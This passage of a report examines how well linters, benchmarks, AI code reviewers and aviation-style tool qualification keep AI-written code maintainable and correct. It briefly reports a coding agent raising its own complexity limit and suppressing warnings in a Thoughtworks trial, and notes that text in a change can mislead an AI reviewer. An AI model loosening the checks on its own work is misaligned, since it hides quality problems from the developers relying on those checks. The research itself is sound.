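Agents often leave old copies behind when they reorganise code. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes 70 tasks in which an agent has to restructure part of a real project without changing its behaviour. Experts wrote criteria for each task, such as removing the old version after moving code to a shared module, and a language model checked the agents' diffs against them. With the same simple agent software, most models passed the tests on 65% to 75% of the tasks, but even the stronger ones met all the essential criteria on no more than about 55%. A common failure was leaving the original code in place after moving its logic to a new shared module. A linter can report some leftovers, such as unused imports, but it doesn't flag an old copy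 that other code still calls.

### A trial of the warnings

*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), published on Martin Fowler's website, describes a trial at the consultancy Thoughtworks in which a developer had coding agents rebuild an internal dashboard from scratch. The agents got almost no written guidance on code quality, so any improvement had to come from the tools' warnings.

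Limits on file length, function length, number of arguments and complexity caught the most typical AI shortcomings, although the linter had all of them off by default. The developer rewrote some warnings to explain what to do, and let the agent raise a limit slightly if refactoring made no sense. The agent often raised the complexity limit, which the developer later found was the only one without an explanation. When the developer pushed back, the agent suggested good refactorings. The raised limits and suppressed warnings turned out to be a good place to start a review.

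To meet the length limits, agents split long interface components into smaller ones, which then had to pass more and more values down a chain. This moved some of the complexity out of the components and into the connections between them.

Dependency rules like the shop's also worked. The agents broke them a few times and corrected themselves, though the developer had to add a rule against files outside the planned folders.

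Counts of the imports and calls between files were much less useful. From these counts, Claude Opus 4.7 named as major problems a component that the developer had introduced on purpose and a data definition shared by the front and back ends, which is common practice. The developer thought one of the model's three findings described in the article deserved investigation. That is one person's judgement of three findings, but it illustrates why a limit on coupling would make a poor gate, since a file that many others use can have the same count whether it is a tangle or a sensible shared part.

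The same model did better when it followed detailed instructions for reviewing modularity and read the code itself. It found three almost identical files for handling requests, and a page with its own version of something that two other pages already shared, much like fault (e). It also explained that a change to how users select dates had required edits to more than 40 files because the code passed the same few values separately at every level. A second run found a problem that the first had missed.

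This study covered one developer and one small application, and nobody built a version without the warnings for comparison. It's better evidence of which warnings are useful to work with than of how much they improve the code.

### Agents that extend their own code

Poor design usually causes no trouble until somebody changes the code, so a benchmark with one task per program can't measure it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, an agent receives a new specification and its own code from the previous one, but not the earlier conversation. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files, then adds JavaScript and C++, and eventually three more languages. An agent that builds the first version around Python alone will have to rewrite much of it. The tests are hidden and check only what the program does,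 so the agent has to choose the design itself.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two properties. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, where each function counts for

complexity × √(lines of code).

Suppose a program has one function with complexity 12 and 49 lines, and four functions with complexity 3 and 16 lines each. The large function counts for 12 × √49 = 84 and each small one for 3 × √16 = 12. Erosion is 84/132, or about 64%.

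The researchers compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python projects.

| | Agents' programs | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in erosion per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

In one program, Claude Opus 4.7's `main()` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The agent repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options and never wrote a helper for them.

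The speed comparison is rough, because a checkpoint adds a feature and a commit may change very little. Erosion is also an imperfect guide to quality. Projects with more than 10,000 stars on GitHub had slightly higher erosion (0.37) than hobby projects with fewer than 100 (0.33). Popular code isn't necessarily maintainable, but if high erosion were severely harmful, it would be odd to find it in so many major projects.

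The agents' programs also failed more tests as they grew. Programs passed the core tests at 64.6% of first checkpoints and 35.5% of final ones, though later specifications may have been harder. No agent solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints.

Newer models have barely improved on that. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's best listed run passes 16.3% of checkpoints. Its erosion is 0.56, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5.5 in the original study. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 14.3% with an erosion of 0.70. Astra's code is less verbose than GPT-5.5's, at 0.16 compared with 0.32.

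### Prompts and running feedback

Orlanski and colleagues found that a prompt listing bad habits to avoid lowered GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models, quality started higher with the prompt but generally declined at about the same rate as without it.

Giving agents measurements while they work has a stronger effect. After each turn that changed code, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026, *Metrics-in-the-Loop*) gave agents a list of the functions changed in that turn whose complexity was above 6. A comparison group got the same instructions at the same moments but no list. On SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Luna's final erosion was 0.70 without the list and close to zero with it. The other three models also ended near zero with the list, and erosion stayed low at every checkpoint.

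Some of this improvement comes from splitting functions into smaller ones. In the example above, an agent could split the function with complexity 12 into one of 7 and one of 6. Erosion would fall from 64% to zero, although the program would still make the same decisions. When Chapados and colleagues merged helpers with a single caller back into that caller, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the models. Those models wrote 14% to 21% less branching in total, so their code was somewhat simpler. Splitting a long function can also make it easier to read.

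The feedback had no detectable effect on hidden-test results for any single model. On SlopCodeBench, when agents also received reports on untested lines, the average change was −1.7 percentage points, with an error range that just included zero. Two ways of filling in missing results gave losses of 2.3 and 4.0 points, so a small drop in performance is possible.

A definite limit at least gives an agent a point at which to stop. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated novice asked agents ten times in a row to refactor 60 Java programs that were mostly small and clean. Complexity and estimated repair costs dropped sharply after the first request and then levelled off, and the code reached the top maintainability rating of SonarQube, a static analyser. Every model went on editing, and the coupling between classes rose, which a team watching only the rating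 would have missed. The simulated user was deliberately unreasonable, but an automatic loop that keeps asking for cleaner code would do much the same.

### Does complicated code make later changes fail?

Limits on code complexity are worth enforcing only if code that breaks them is harder to extend. Two studies tested whether it is by having agents maintain the code.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept the versions that passed the same tests as the human originals, then asked agents to make the next change starting from either the human or the agent version. Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

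Patel and colleagues then examined 405 cases in which the agent succeeded on only one of the two versions. Differences in the complexity or size of the rewritten functions didn't predict which version that was, but differences in how the code handled bad input and errors raised the odds that only the human version led to success by a factor of 1.83. For example, the human code might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's code carries on with a default.

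Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested agents on 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once on the developers' code and once on their own earlier work. They solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks on their own code, but in two thirds of these cases that code already failed tests for an earlier task. Where it passed them all, agents completed the next task without breaking earlier work 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% on the developers' code, a difference well within the margin of error. No property of the earlier change, including its size and complexity, predicted that an agent would fail on its own code but succeed on the developers'.

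Both studies trace much of the trouble to behaviour rather than tangled structure, so a team should probably strengthen its tests before it tightens its complexity limits. But neither study went beyond three steps, and the typical project in Pan and colleagues' study had 1,744 lines. The damage from bad structure may appear only after years or in a much larger codebase. The studies also didn't measure how hard the code was for a person to change.

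### Should reviewers judge design on the diff?

Monperrus argues that teams should protect a system's architecture through design documents, written records of design decisions and dedicated architecture reviews. He considers pull requests the wrong place to do this because reviewers overwhelmingly comment on surface defects and style.

The figures from Microsoft support him only in part. Bacchelli and Bird sorted review comments there, and about one in 95 pointed out a high-level defect. At that rate, a team that writes 20 comments a day would get about one a week, which may be worth having. The count leaves out design advice that Bacchelli and Bird classed as code improvement.

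The other objection is that design erodes through changes too small for any design document. An architecture review would be unlikely to discuss the seventh pair of branches in `main()`, or `money_text`, but someone reading the diff could easily miss both. A few more lines in a long function look harmless, and the diff shows the new helper but not the old one, so the reviewer has to know already that the shop's code has one. Diffs do show one sign of erosion. The Thoughtworks developer usually notices trouble first when small adjustments start to touch more files, and a script can track how many files each change touches.

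A periodic review of the whole codebase, like the one in the trial, can find duplicates that no single diff reveals, but only after the merge, when other code may already depend on them. This hardly matters for a copied helper, which an agent can remove a week later. It matters more for a choice that spreads, like the separately passed dates, which had reached more than 40 files before the review explained the problem. Having a person review design before a merge is therefore most useful for changes that later code will copy or depend on, such as a new module or a shared interface, and for changes that raise a limit. Monperrus would still have a person approve novel architecture, which would cover some of these changes, but the first function to pass those dates separately probably wouldn't have looked novel.

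## Can an AI reviewer supply the judgement that fixed checks lack?

A linter can't recognise that two differently written functions do the same job, but a language model sometimes can. An AI reviewer is a language model that receives the diff, usually with the task description and the rest of the codebase, and writes comments or a verdict. Some can also run the code. In the refund function, an AI reviewer might infer from the shop's other pages that customers may only touch their own orders (fault (d)), or find the helper that `money_text` copies (fault (e)). The 30-day deadline (fault (f)) appears in neither the code nor the task, so the reviewer could at most ask whether there is one.

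Unlike a test or linter, an AI reviewer is probabilistic, so a second run may catch a fault that the first missed. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) repeated 20 reviews in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* and no verdict changed, though with so few repeats the true rate of change could be as high as 16%. Individual findings vary more. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared separate reviews of the same material by the same model. Of the errors that either review found, both found only about half. Text inside a change, such as a code comment, can also mislead the model that reviews it.

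### Monperrus's three claims

Monperrus argues that agents should take over most review:

- Agents can meet every goal of review more cheaply and quickly than people. They can find defects, enforce style, check security, and spread knowledge by writing explanations and updating documentation.
- Having people review agents' code is a dead end. People can't spot subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines, and they can't keep up with the volume.
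- The balance of costs and benefits has flipped. Human review costs as much as ever, while fewer and fewer defects are ones that only a person would catch.

His position paper contains no new experiments. He lists as an open question how agents compare with human reviewers on a controlled set of known defects, and acknowledges that claims about which is better rest on indirect evidence until someone tests this.

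### Do agents find as many faults as people?

Much of Monperrus's evidence comes from SWE-bench, which gives agents a description of the problem, but a reviewer has to notice the problem unaided. Newer benchmarks test this ability directly.

| Source | What the AI reviewer had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Bugs that human reviewers caught | 79.6% (best reviewer) |
| Yang and colleagues | Bugs that human reviewers missed | 64.2% (best reviewer) |
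| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Issues that human reviewers raised | about 40% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Faults in changes that projects had merged | about 33% (best reviewers) |
| Shen and colleagues | Wrong patches that passed a benchmark's tests | 55% (best setting) |

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex, Devin Review and PR-Agent. A separate coding agent revised the code based on each tool's comments, and tests then checked whether the issue was fixed. This avoids judging whether two differently worded comments mean the same thing.

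In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 known faults in Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced the faulty lines, then asked AI reviewers to review those pull requests. The best systems used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which are no longer the strongest models. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the faults, although language models rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team could therefore like an AI reviewer's comments even if the reviewer misses most faults. Pereira and colleagues advise using such agents to assist human reviewers, not to decide what is merged.

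Neither benchmark can show whether agents or people are better reviewers. The faults that Pereira and colleagues used had already got into the projects, so any human reviewers had missed them. Catching a third of such faults is useful. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* has the reverse problem, because it contains only issues that a person found.

Shen and colleagues come closest to testing an AI reviewer as a gate. They had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches for Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were judged wrong after stronger tests and a later check of the labels. Claude Opus 5.5, working at high effort, rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches and 2 of the 35 correct ones, for a recall of 55% and a precision of 94%. At low effort it accepted two thirds of the wrong patches. Whenever a model skipped its reasoning step,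 it accepted the patch.

The true recall may be higher. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task may not require the behaviour that the stronger test checks, so some of the "missed" patches may be acceptable. Django is also famous enough for Opus 5.5 to remember it, and the model could often reproduce the official fix from the problem description alone. Reviews that seemed to rely on this memory accepted more wrong patches (71%, compared with 46% for the other reviews), though harder patches could also explain the difference. Shen works on a product that uses an AI reviewer to check every change, so his finding that no setting makes a strong gate goes against his commercial interest.

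The low rate of false alarms may not carry over to other set-ups, because Shen and colleagues told the models to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional defect. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models asked whether code meets its requirements tend to find fault with correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

### Do developers act on the comments?

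*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments by AI reviewers on Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. But an earlier study cited in the paper found that 60% to 70% of AI comments were left unresolved.

These rates are weak evidence that the comments were right. On GitHub, "resolved" means that somebody closed the discussion, which a developer can do without changing any code. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) makes this point about resolution rates in general, including the 73.8% that the company Beko reported for its own AI reviewer. Cynthia and colleagues also give conflicting years for their data.

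The refusals are better evidence about judgement. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that developers had left unresolved. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment. In 112, the developer replied that the code was deliberate, most often because of project constraints that the agent couldn't see, and in 67 the developer said the suggestion was wrong. In one case, an agent proposed a different way of logging, and the developer answered that the existing way was intentional.

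### Is human review of agents' code a dead end?

The evidence on volume supports Monperrus. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled, automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment.

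He also claims that people can't give real assurance even when they try, because errors in agents' code are invisible without running the tests or tracing the data. But people can run the code too. He cites the 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues to show that reviewers rubber-stamp agents' code, but that paper predates coding agents. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes the fintech startup where Manji is technical lead. Its two engineers said that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. One of them ran a test from an agent's pull request five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed on the server. Reading the diff alone added little. Two engineers are very few, but their account suggests that what a reviewer checks a change against matters more than whether the reviewer is a person.

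Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily make it easier for human reviewers to keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked, 71% said their reviewing had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. But developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. Overloaded developers may be the most likely to use AI reviewers, which would hide a benefit. Neither this survey nor the study of the company with the output target was a controlled trial, so they can't isolate the effect of an AI reviewer.

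### Have the costs flipped?

Monperrus is right that AI review is cheap. At high effort, a review by Opus 5.5 cost about 12 cents and typically took less than a minute. (He also calls agents' reviews "deterministic", which they are not.)

What a team gets for the money depends on how many bad changes arrive. Suppose agents submit 1,000 patches that pass the tests and 167 of them are wrong, which is roughly the share that the stronger tests rejected for Django. At the rates that Shen and colleagues measured, Opus 5.5 would make these decisions:

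| | Rejected | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| 167 wrong patches | 91 | 76 |
| 833 correct patches | 48 | 785 |

For about $120, the team more than halves the number of wrong patches it merges. It also rejects 48 good ones, about a third of all its rejections. That is a good price for an extra check, but the team still merges 76 wrong patches. Whether a person should look for them depends on how many a person would find, and Shen and colleagues didn't have people review the same patches. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the best AI reviewer missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, so dropping the human reviewers would have let some real bugs through.

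### Does a model miss its own mistakes?

The AI product that writes a pull request often reviews it too. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 208,145 agent-written pull requests reviewed by the same product and 45,269 reviewed by a different one. People may also have reviewed these pull requests, and different products can run on the same model.

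*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family share training data and therefore blind spots. The experiments support this hypothesis only in part.

*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had models modernise old code and then asked each model whether its new version behaved the same. On average, the models caught about 68% of their own accidental changes in behaviour, ranging from none for one model to all for another. Some correctly explained how the old and new versions of Python divide numbers differently, which caused the error, but still said that the behaviour had not changed.

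In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs that a prover had shown to be vulnerable, and flagged 70 of them (79%). But they were told to look for security flaws, and every program had one, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

A different model may be a better reviewer than the one that wrote the work. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by Opus in a new session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, though, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer and not from its being a different model. A small model from another company did no better than Opus. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Song could not verify some of the records for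 the same-model reviews.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the draft and submitted a final version without running anything.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

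The figures are the shares of problems solved. GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, so it must have caught at least some of its own mistakes. When it reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 wrong programs and broke 13 correct ones. Review by a different model helped when the reviewer was the stronger of the two and hurt when it was the weaker. The results may differ on ordinary pull requests, because competition problems fully state what the program must do. Also, a reviewer that only comments can't break the code itself.

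When two models find different faults in the same change, the difference may be only run-to-run variation. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports such a result for one change and warns that two runs of the same model might have differed as much. A team would have to run each model several times to tell whether the models themselves differ.

Giving a reviewer a source outside the code to check against may help more than adding a second model, because that source doesn't depend on the author's assumptions. An AI reviewer that has the payment service's documentation can discover that the service expects euros, whichever company made the model. A person who only confirms an agent's findings has the same problem as a second model because, as Manji points out, that person may also miss what the agent missed.

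### Where Monperrus would keep people

For changes that are not high-risk, novel or regulated, Monperrus proposes that a person read at most a summary of what several agents agreed on, and step in when the agents flag uncertainty. He concedes that a model may silently approve a defect that a human reviewer would have questioned. To guard against this, he would require several agents, possibly based on different models, to agree. Like stacked gates, this works only to the extent that the agents miss different defects.

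His conclusion also makes an exception for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given. This exception covers many more changes than it appears to. The refund function falls under it because of the missing deadline, but nothing in the pull request would show that, and the agents would have no reason to flag uncertainty.

Companies differ in how much authority they give these reviewers. According to Manji, approvals by GitHub's Copilot reviewer can now count towards the number a project requires, and Anthropic reports that its engineers review the intent of a change instead of every line. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, describes a company that runs specialised AI reviewers on each change, with fewer for small changes and the full set for large or security-sensitive ones. That company says its AI reviewers are weaker at judging architecture,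 effects on other systems and subtle timing bugs, and leaves those to people.

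## When do safety standards let a tool replace a human check?

A missed software fault in an aircraft, car or train can kill people, so these industries had to decide how far to trust automatic checks long before AI reviewers existed. Their standards set conditions under which a tool may replace a human check. Aviation's are the most explicit, and let a manufacturer drop a human check if it can show that the tool gives at least as much confidence as the check it replaces.

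### What aviation requires of source code

The main standard for aviation software is DO-178C, which the American organisation RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE finished in 2011. A separate safety assessment first gives each piece of software a level, based on the worst that could happen if it malfunctioned.

| Level | Worst effect of misbehaving software | Code that the tests must exercise |
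|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement and decision, and each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No minimum |

DO-178C then sets objectives for the team, with more of them at higher levels. From Level C upwards, the team must show that the source code complies with its requirements and the architecture, follows the coding standard, can be traced to the requirements, and is accurate and consistent. Level B adds that the code must be verifiable. Teams show all of this through reviews, which rely on a person's judgement, and analyses, which anyone can repeat. At Level D, the team tests the program against its requirements, but no objective requires a review of the source code.

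Reviewers in aviation also have more to compare the code with than the shop's reviewer, who has only "let customers claim refunds". At Level C and stricter levels, a team writes low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. For the refund function, one requirement might be "refuse the request if earlier refunds plus the new amount exceed the payment". A reviewer who compares the code with that sentence will probably notice fault (c), the second partial refund.

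Some DO-178C objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the developer does the check. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reconstructs the argument behind the standard. By its account, Level B adds 13 independence requirements, including checks that the source code complies with the low-level requirements and that the tests exercised every decision. Level A adds more, but DO-178C does not require independence at any level for the check against the coding standard, so programmers may do that check on their own code.

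Holloway and Graydon also found that the standard seldom gives reasons for its objectives. The committee that wrote it agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less on why. This makes a review harder to replace, because a tool can meet the wording of an objective and still miss something reviewers used to notice along the way.

### Tests for each condition

Aviation's version of line coverage, called structural coverage, is stricter than the usual kind. The tests must be based on the requirements, not the code. At Level A, they must also reach 100% modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

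Suppose the shop has written down its deadline and the function now contains this line:

```python
if order.refunded + amount > order.total or order.age_days > 30:
    raise RefundError("refund not allowed")
```

For an order of €50 with no earlier refunds, MC/DC needs three tests:

| Request | Too much money? | Too late? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 on day 5 | no | no | pay |
| €60 on day 5 | yes | no | refuse |
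| €20 on day 40 | no | yes | refuse |

The first two tests run every line and make the decision come out both true and false, so they would be enough at Level B. If the agent had typed 300 instead of 30, those two would still pass and only the third would fail. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so ten conditions need at least 11, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

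Because the tests come from the requirements, a line that none of them runs needs an explanation. *DO-178C & Structural Coverage Analysis*, from the testing-tool vendor LDRA, describes looking for such lines as a way to find code that the tests haven't exercised enough. The cause may be a missing test, a missing requirement or dead code, which cannot run whatever the input. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* says the team has to deal with dead code. A special case that an agent added without being asked would also show up as code that no test runs. Level A requires extra checks on the compiled program as well, because compilers can add instructions that don't correspond to any line of source code.

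Like the other gates, these tests would miss an unwritten rule such as the 30-day deadline, fault (f). Holloway and Graydon note that DO-178C only ensures that software correctly implements its requirements, even bad ones, and relies on a separate process to get the requirements right. They conclude that DO-178C alone would serve a community badly if its developers usually write their own requirements. Most teams that use coding agents work that way.

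When the requirements leave a decision open, the standard obliges the team to record its choice as a "derived requirement" and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. An agent that followed this rule would have to report "refunds are possible at any time", and someone at the refunds desk could object.

### When does a tool need to be qualified?

Aircraft makers qualify their tools under DO-330, a companion to DO-178C. Not every tool needs it. The consultancy AFuzion reduces the decision to one question in *DO-330 Introduction*: will anyone verify the tool's output in some other way? If so, the team can usually use the tool without qualifying it. If not, the team finds the tool qualification level (TQL) from the software's level and the harm the tool could do. TQL-1 is the strictest. Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, gives these levels:

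| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft's software (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, where the team also uses the result to drop another activity (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other activity dropped (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

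Most teams can meet TQL-5. They must write down what they need the tool to do, install it where they will use it, test that it does those things there, and check whether its known bugs affect that use. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that they can do this without any data from the tool's developer. At TQL-4, the documentation must describe every function of the tool and how its parts fit together, and someone must verify that the tool matches that description. At TQL-1, qualifying the tool takes about as much work as developing the aircraft software itself.

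### One static analyser, two uses

Suppose a team is writing Level B software and its coding standard has 100 rules, such as a ban on using a variable before the program has given it a value. An analyser can check 80 of them. The team states in its certification plan that the analyser will replace manual review against those 80 rules, which requires qualifying the analyser at TQL-5. For each rule, the team runs the analyser on one small program that breaks the rule and one that doesn't, using the same computers and settings as for the real code.

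The analyser then lets reviewers ignore the 80 rules, which replaces most of their work for one objective. Reviewers still have to check the other 20 rules and establish that the code meets its requirements and fits the architecture.

The requirement to test the tool in place matters even when the tool is certified. Synopsys's Coverity analyser has a certificate under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, but Synopsys tells customers that they must still validate it in their own build environment, because an installation mistake could make it miss defects. Pothon adds that nobody can qualify a tool once for every project, because qualification applies to a specific system whose plan names the tool. Before relying on a gate, a commercial team could do a similar check with little effort by planting one violation of each rule and seeing whether the gate reports it.

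Now suppose the same analyser also checks for arithmetic that could produce a number too large to store. It finds none, so the team proposes to skip some of the tests that feed the program extreme values. The same analyser now needs TQL-4, because the team wants credit for an activity that the analyser doesn't perform. Pothon explains that DO-178C depends on several filters to catch errors, and the team is proposing to remove one.

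A team that can't meet TQL-4 can qualify the analyser at TQL-5 and keep the tests. Pothon also describes a gradual route, in which the team runs the tool alongside the human activity and records what each finds. If the human activity detects no errors over a long period, the team can use that record to argue for dropping the activity. LDRA's guide to DO-330 allows only direct verification of the tool in civil aviation, so the team may need to persuade the certification authority.

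The gradual route is probably the most useful idea here for ordinary software teams, because it lets them count what review finds instead of debating whether review is necessary. They would need to count many reviews, though. By the rule of three, if 300 reviews found no new faults, the true share of reviews that would find one could still be up to about 1%, at 95% confidence.

The distinction between the two uses is fairly new, as the previous standard, DO-178B, had one category for all verification tools. In *AMC 20-115D*, the European aviation regulator EASA still lets companies with established DO-178B processes use them for new projects if the processes have no known deficiencies. Those companies can presumably still drop a further activity with the lighter kind of qualification.

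### Code generators whose output nobody has to review

Aviation already allows one kind of tool, the autocode generator, to write code that nobody reviews as they would hand-written code. It translates a model, such as a diagram of a control system, into source code. Because the generator can insert errors, it needs TQL-1 qualification for Level A software. Pothon calls it the main and perhaps the only example in this category.

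The generator's developer must write down every rule for translating the model into code. Reviewers check the rules, and tests check that the generator follows them. Once the generator passes, the team can claim credit for the objectives that source code review would otherwise meet. The team must still confirm that the generator processed the whole model, and it can estimate running time and memory use only after the code exists. In some arrangements, qualifying the generator can also replace part of the testing.

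Qualification saves work because the developer verifies the translation from model to code once, while a team that reviewed the code would have to check it again for every version. But qualification shows only that the code matches the model. People still have to review the model, because an error in it, such as a wrong deadline, would carry over into the code.

### Could a language model be qualified in the same way?

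A language model that writes flight software can insert errors into it, so for Level A software the model would need TQL-1 if nobody checked its output. Current models can't realistically meet that standard.

First, no one can write down the model's translation rules. A generator has a correct output for each diagram, but a request such as "let customers claim refunds" has many acceptable programs and even more wrong ones. The model may also write different code each time, but making its output repeatable wouldn't help much because testers would still have no rule to check the code against.

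Test coverage would also be almost meaningless for a language model. Testers can see which branches of a conventional code generator have run, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and even a single request uses a large share of them. Any change to a qualified tool also means working out what to verify again, and AI companies replace their models every few months.

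Wei and Zhu (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*. They argue that language models give no formal guarantee that their code is correct, so code from a model alone has no path to certification under DO-178C, IEC 61508 or ISO 26262, the standard for cars.

The team can instead treat the model like a programmer. Aviation checks programmers' code rather than qualifying the programmers, and the team can check the model's code against the same objectives. The team would still need to do all the reviews, except any that qualified tools replace.

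DO-330's supporting material covers qualified tools that check the output of unqualified ones. Pothon lists what the team has to consider:

- whether the qualified tool covers every objective that applies to the output
- whether the team has configured and run it correctly
- whether one error could affect both tools, for example through a shared library
- whether the unqualified tool could interfere with the checker

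The last two also matter when a coding agent can edit its gates or shares a model with its reviewer. Pothon suggests using separate teams, separate development processes or different technical approaches to avoid shared errors. When an objective requires independence, the two tools need further separation. This is stricter than requiring only a different person, and it would be hard to argue that a second session of the same model meets it.

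Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues, in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, tried this approach on Kind 2, a program that searches a system's possible states for violations of a rule. They had Kind 2 produce a proof of each result that a much simpler proof checker could verify, so they could qualify the checker instead of Kind 2. The same reasoning would apply to a language model that writes proofs.

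Wei and Zhu apply the idea to AI-written Java. Their pipeline extracts three kinds of formal description from the code, gives each to a different verifier, and sends every failure back to the model for correction. They claim that the result is evidence relevant to certification, but only "a step toward certification". The extraction is one weak point, because if it loses a detail of the Java code, the verifiers will check a description of a slightly different program. A team that wanted to drop reviews on this basis would probably have to qualify the extraction as well.

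### Proofs in place of some tests

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, recognises three kinds of analysis: deductive methods such as theorem proving; model checking, which Kind 2 does; and abstract interpretation, which calculates limits on the values a program can produce. An analysis counts only if it is sound, which according to AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* means that it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true".

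Most commercial security analysers would fail this condition, since their makers accept missed faults. A sound analyser raises more false alarms instead, and people have to deal with what it can't decide. MathWorks' *Qualified Code Verification* describes how the company's Polyspace Code Prover colours each line of code. Green lines are free of the errors it looks for, red lines contain a proven error, and grey lines can never run. Orange lines might contain an error, and someone may need to examine them by hand. A team can measure how much reading the tool saves by counting the orange lines.

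Formal methods can directly replace some reviews. According to an article in Military Embedded Systems, low-level requirements written as contracts in SPARK, a programming language built for verification, are precise by design and can't contradict each other. Reviewers no longer have to look for vague or conflicting wording, but they must still decide whether the contracts are right.

Replacing unit tests with proofs takes more justification. A test runs the compiled program, while a proof usually concerns the source code, so the team also needs a reason to believe that the compiler preserved the proved properties. Dropping tests also removes the coverage figures that would have revealed unrequested code, so the team has to find it another way.

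### Cars and railways

Under the car industry's ISO 26262, a team first rates a tool's impact as TI1 if a malfunction could neither insert nor hide an error in safety-related software, and TI2 if it could do either. The team then rates its confidence that the rest of its process would prevent or detect the malfunction, from TD1 (high) to TD3 (low). The two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL).

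| | TD1: would very likely notice | TD2: might notice | TD3: probably wouldn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no impact | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: possible impact | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For other tools, the qualification methods depend on the TCL and on how dangerous a failure of the car's system would be. LDRA lists four methods: a record of successful use, an evaluation of how the developer made the tool, development of the tool to a safety standard, and direct verification.

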